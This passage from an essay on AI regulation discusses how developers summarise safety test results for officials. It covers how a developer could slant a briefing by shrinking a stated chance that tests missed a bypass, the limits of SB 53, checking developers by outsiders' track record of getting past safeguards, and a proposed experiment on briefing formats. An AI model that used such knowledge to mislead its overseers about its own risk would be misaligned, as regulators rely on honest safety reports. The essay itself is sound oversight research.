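A developer can slant a short summary more easily than a long report. In the invented example, lowering the 5% to 2% brings the average to just under 5 in 1,000, so the model passes. No test result contradicts the 2%, because that figure is about what the test couldn't detect. A briefing that gave only the combined number would hide the change.

SB 53 offers some protection by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. It would be very hard to prove that a developer who wrote 2% believed 5%. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

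A track record would be better evidence. If a developer estimates a 5% chance that its tests missed a way past each of 40 safeguards, outsiders should get past about two of them. If they get past eight, the official has reason to distrust the developer's next 5% estimate. This checks the developer's calibration rather than the reader's. But a track record takes years to build, and outsiders have to be free to try to get past the safeguards. An auditor could supply the estimate instead, but under the US accord the auditors report to the company's board.

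Summaries can also contain errors when the writer has no motive to mislead. To show what plain language could do, Brooks and colleagues rewrote part of Meta's model card for Llama 3.1. Their version is much easier to read, but it leaves out the amount of training data. It also says that no human monitored the base model's training, which isn't in the passages of the card that they quote. An official reading the rewrite would need the original to notice either change.

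The other objection is that auditors and outside researchers can't check a five-line briefing without the detail behind it, which they needed to find the errors in Anthropic's cards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which informed SB 53, sums up its approach as "trust but verify" and recommends ways to check developers' safety claims independently.

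Layered documents are meant to serve both kinds of reader. Bommasani and colleagues put an executive summary with eight principles before a report of nearly 40 pages, and the International AI Safety Report also comes with summaries. The June system card showed that layers alone aren't enough. A useful short layer would cite the page that supports each claim, give exactly the same ratings as the body, and include every qualifier that could change the reader's decision.

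Software can maintain these links. Reuel and colleagues' website links each score, through levels of increasing detail, to the exact subset of questions and scoring rule behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH links to the model's accuracy on advanced problems in a version called MATH-500, so a reader can see that the score covers less than the benchmark's name suggests.

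Most officials will still read only the first layer, and a good briefing could make them overconfident, just as five minutes of reading made students overconfident when they diagnosed illnesses. The fifth line is meant to prevent this by naming the next piece of evidence to ask for, but no experiment has shown that such a line works.

### The missing experiment

Wilson and colleagues want researchers to compare their card with other ways of communicating facts about AI. For regulators, the most useful comparison would randomly assign officials to see one of three versions of the same test result. One group would see only the headline figure (no harmful answers in 3,000 attempts, upper bound 0.1%). A second would see that figure with separate qualifiers, as in most system cards, and a third would see one combined figure. A fourth group could see the five-line briefing, which gives the combined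 figure and its parts.

Researchers can score the answers only if they know the truth, which is rarely possible with real safeguards, so they could invent safeguards instead. A computer would randomly determine whether each test had missed something, using the chance stated in the materials, and then simulate the attacks. Participants would estimate the probability that more than 5 in 1,000 harmful requests would succeed, and the number they expected to succeed. The combined figure directly answers the second question but could mislead people about the first. A reader who sees "11 in 1,000" next to a limit of 5 may feel sure that the safeguard will exceed the limit, when the probability of that is 5%.

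The chance of a miss should vary between cases. If it were always 5%, a reader who ignored it and answered 0% would have a Brier score of 0.05, while a perfectly calibrated reader would score 0.0475. No realistic experiment could rely on such a small difference. With chances of 5%, 20% and 40%, the same two readers would average about 0.217 and 0.149.

Some questions should also come from real cases, such as whether outside testers got past a particular safeguard within three months of a model's release. These would be more realistic, but some participants would remember what happened, and there may not be enough cases with a clear outcome. Everyone should have the same few minutes to read, because a format that helps only readers with plenty of time wouldn't help the official who has to read the briefing just before the meeting.

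Finding participants would be the hardest part. Researchers would need around 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the drug experiments, about 0.3 standard deviations. Four groups would require about 700 people, although fewer might be enough if each person judged many cases. Few governments have that many people working on AI. Officials who review drugs, aircraft or power stations would be reasonable substitutes, as would compliance experts like those Bogucka and colleagues recruited.

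If people given separate caveats did no better than people given only the headline figure, developers would have good reason to stop relying on caveats to correct their ratings. If they did worse, the caveats would be doing harm. If people given the combined figure did better, the result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers would have written honest briefings. To check this, the researchers could give some participants a briefing from a developer that estimated 2% but whose tests had missed something in 10% of past cases. They could let participants ask for that record and see whether those shown the 2% were more likely to ask than those shown only the total.
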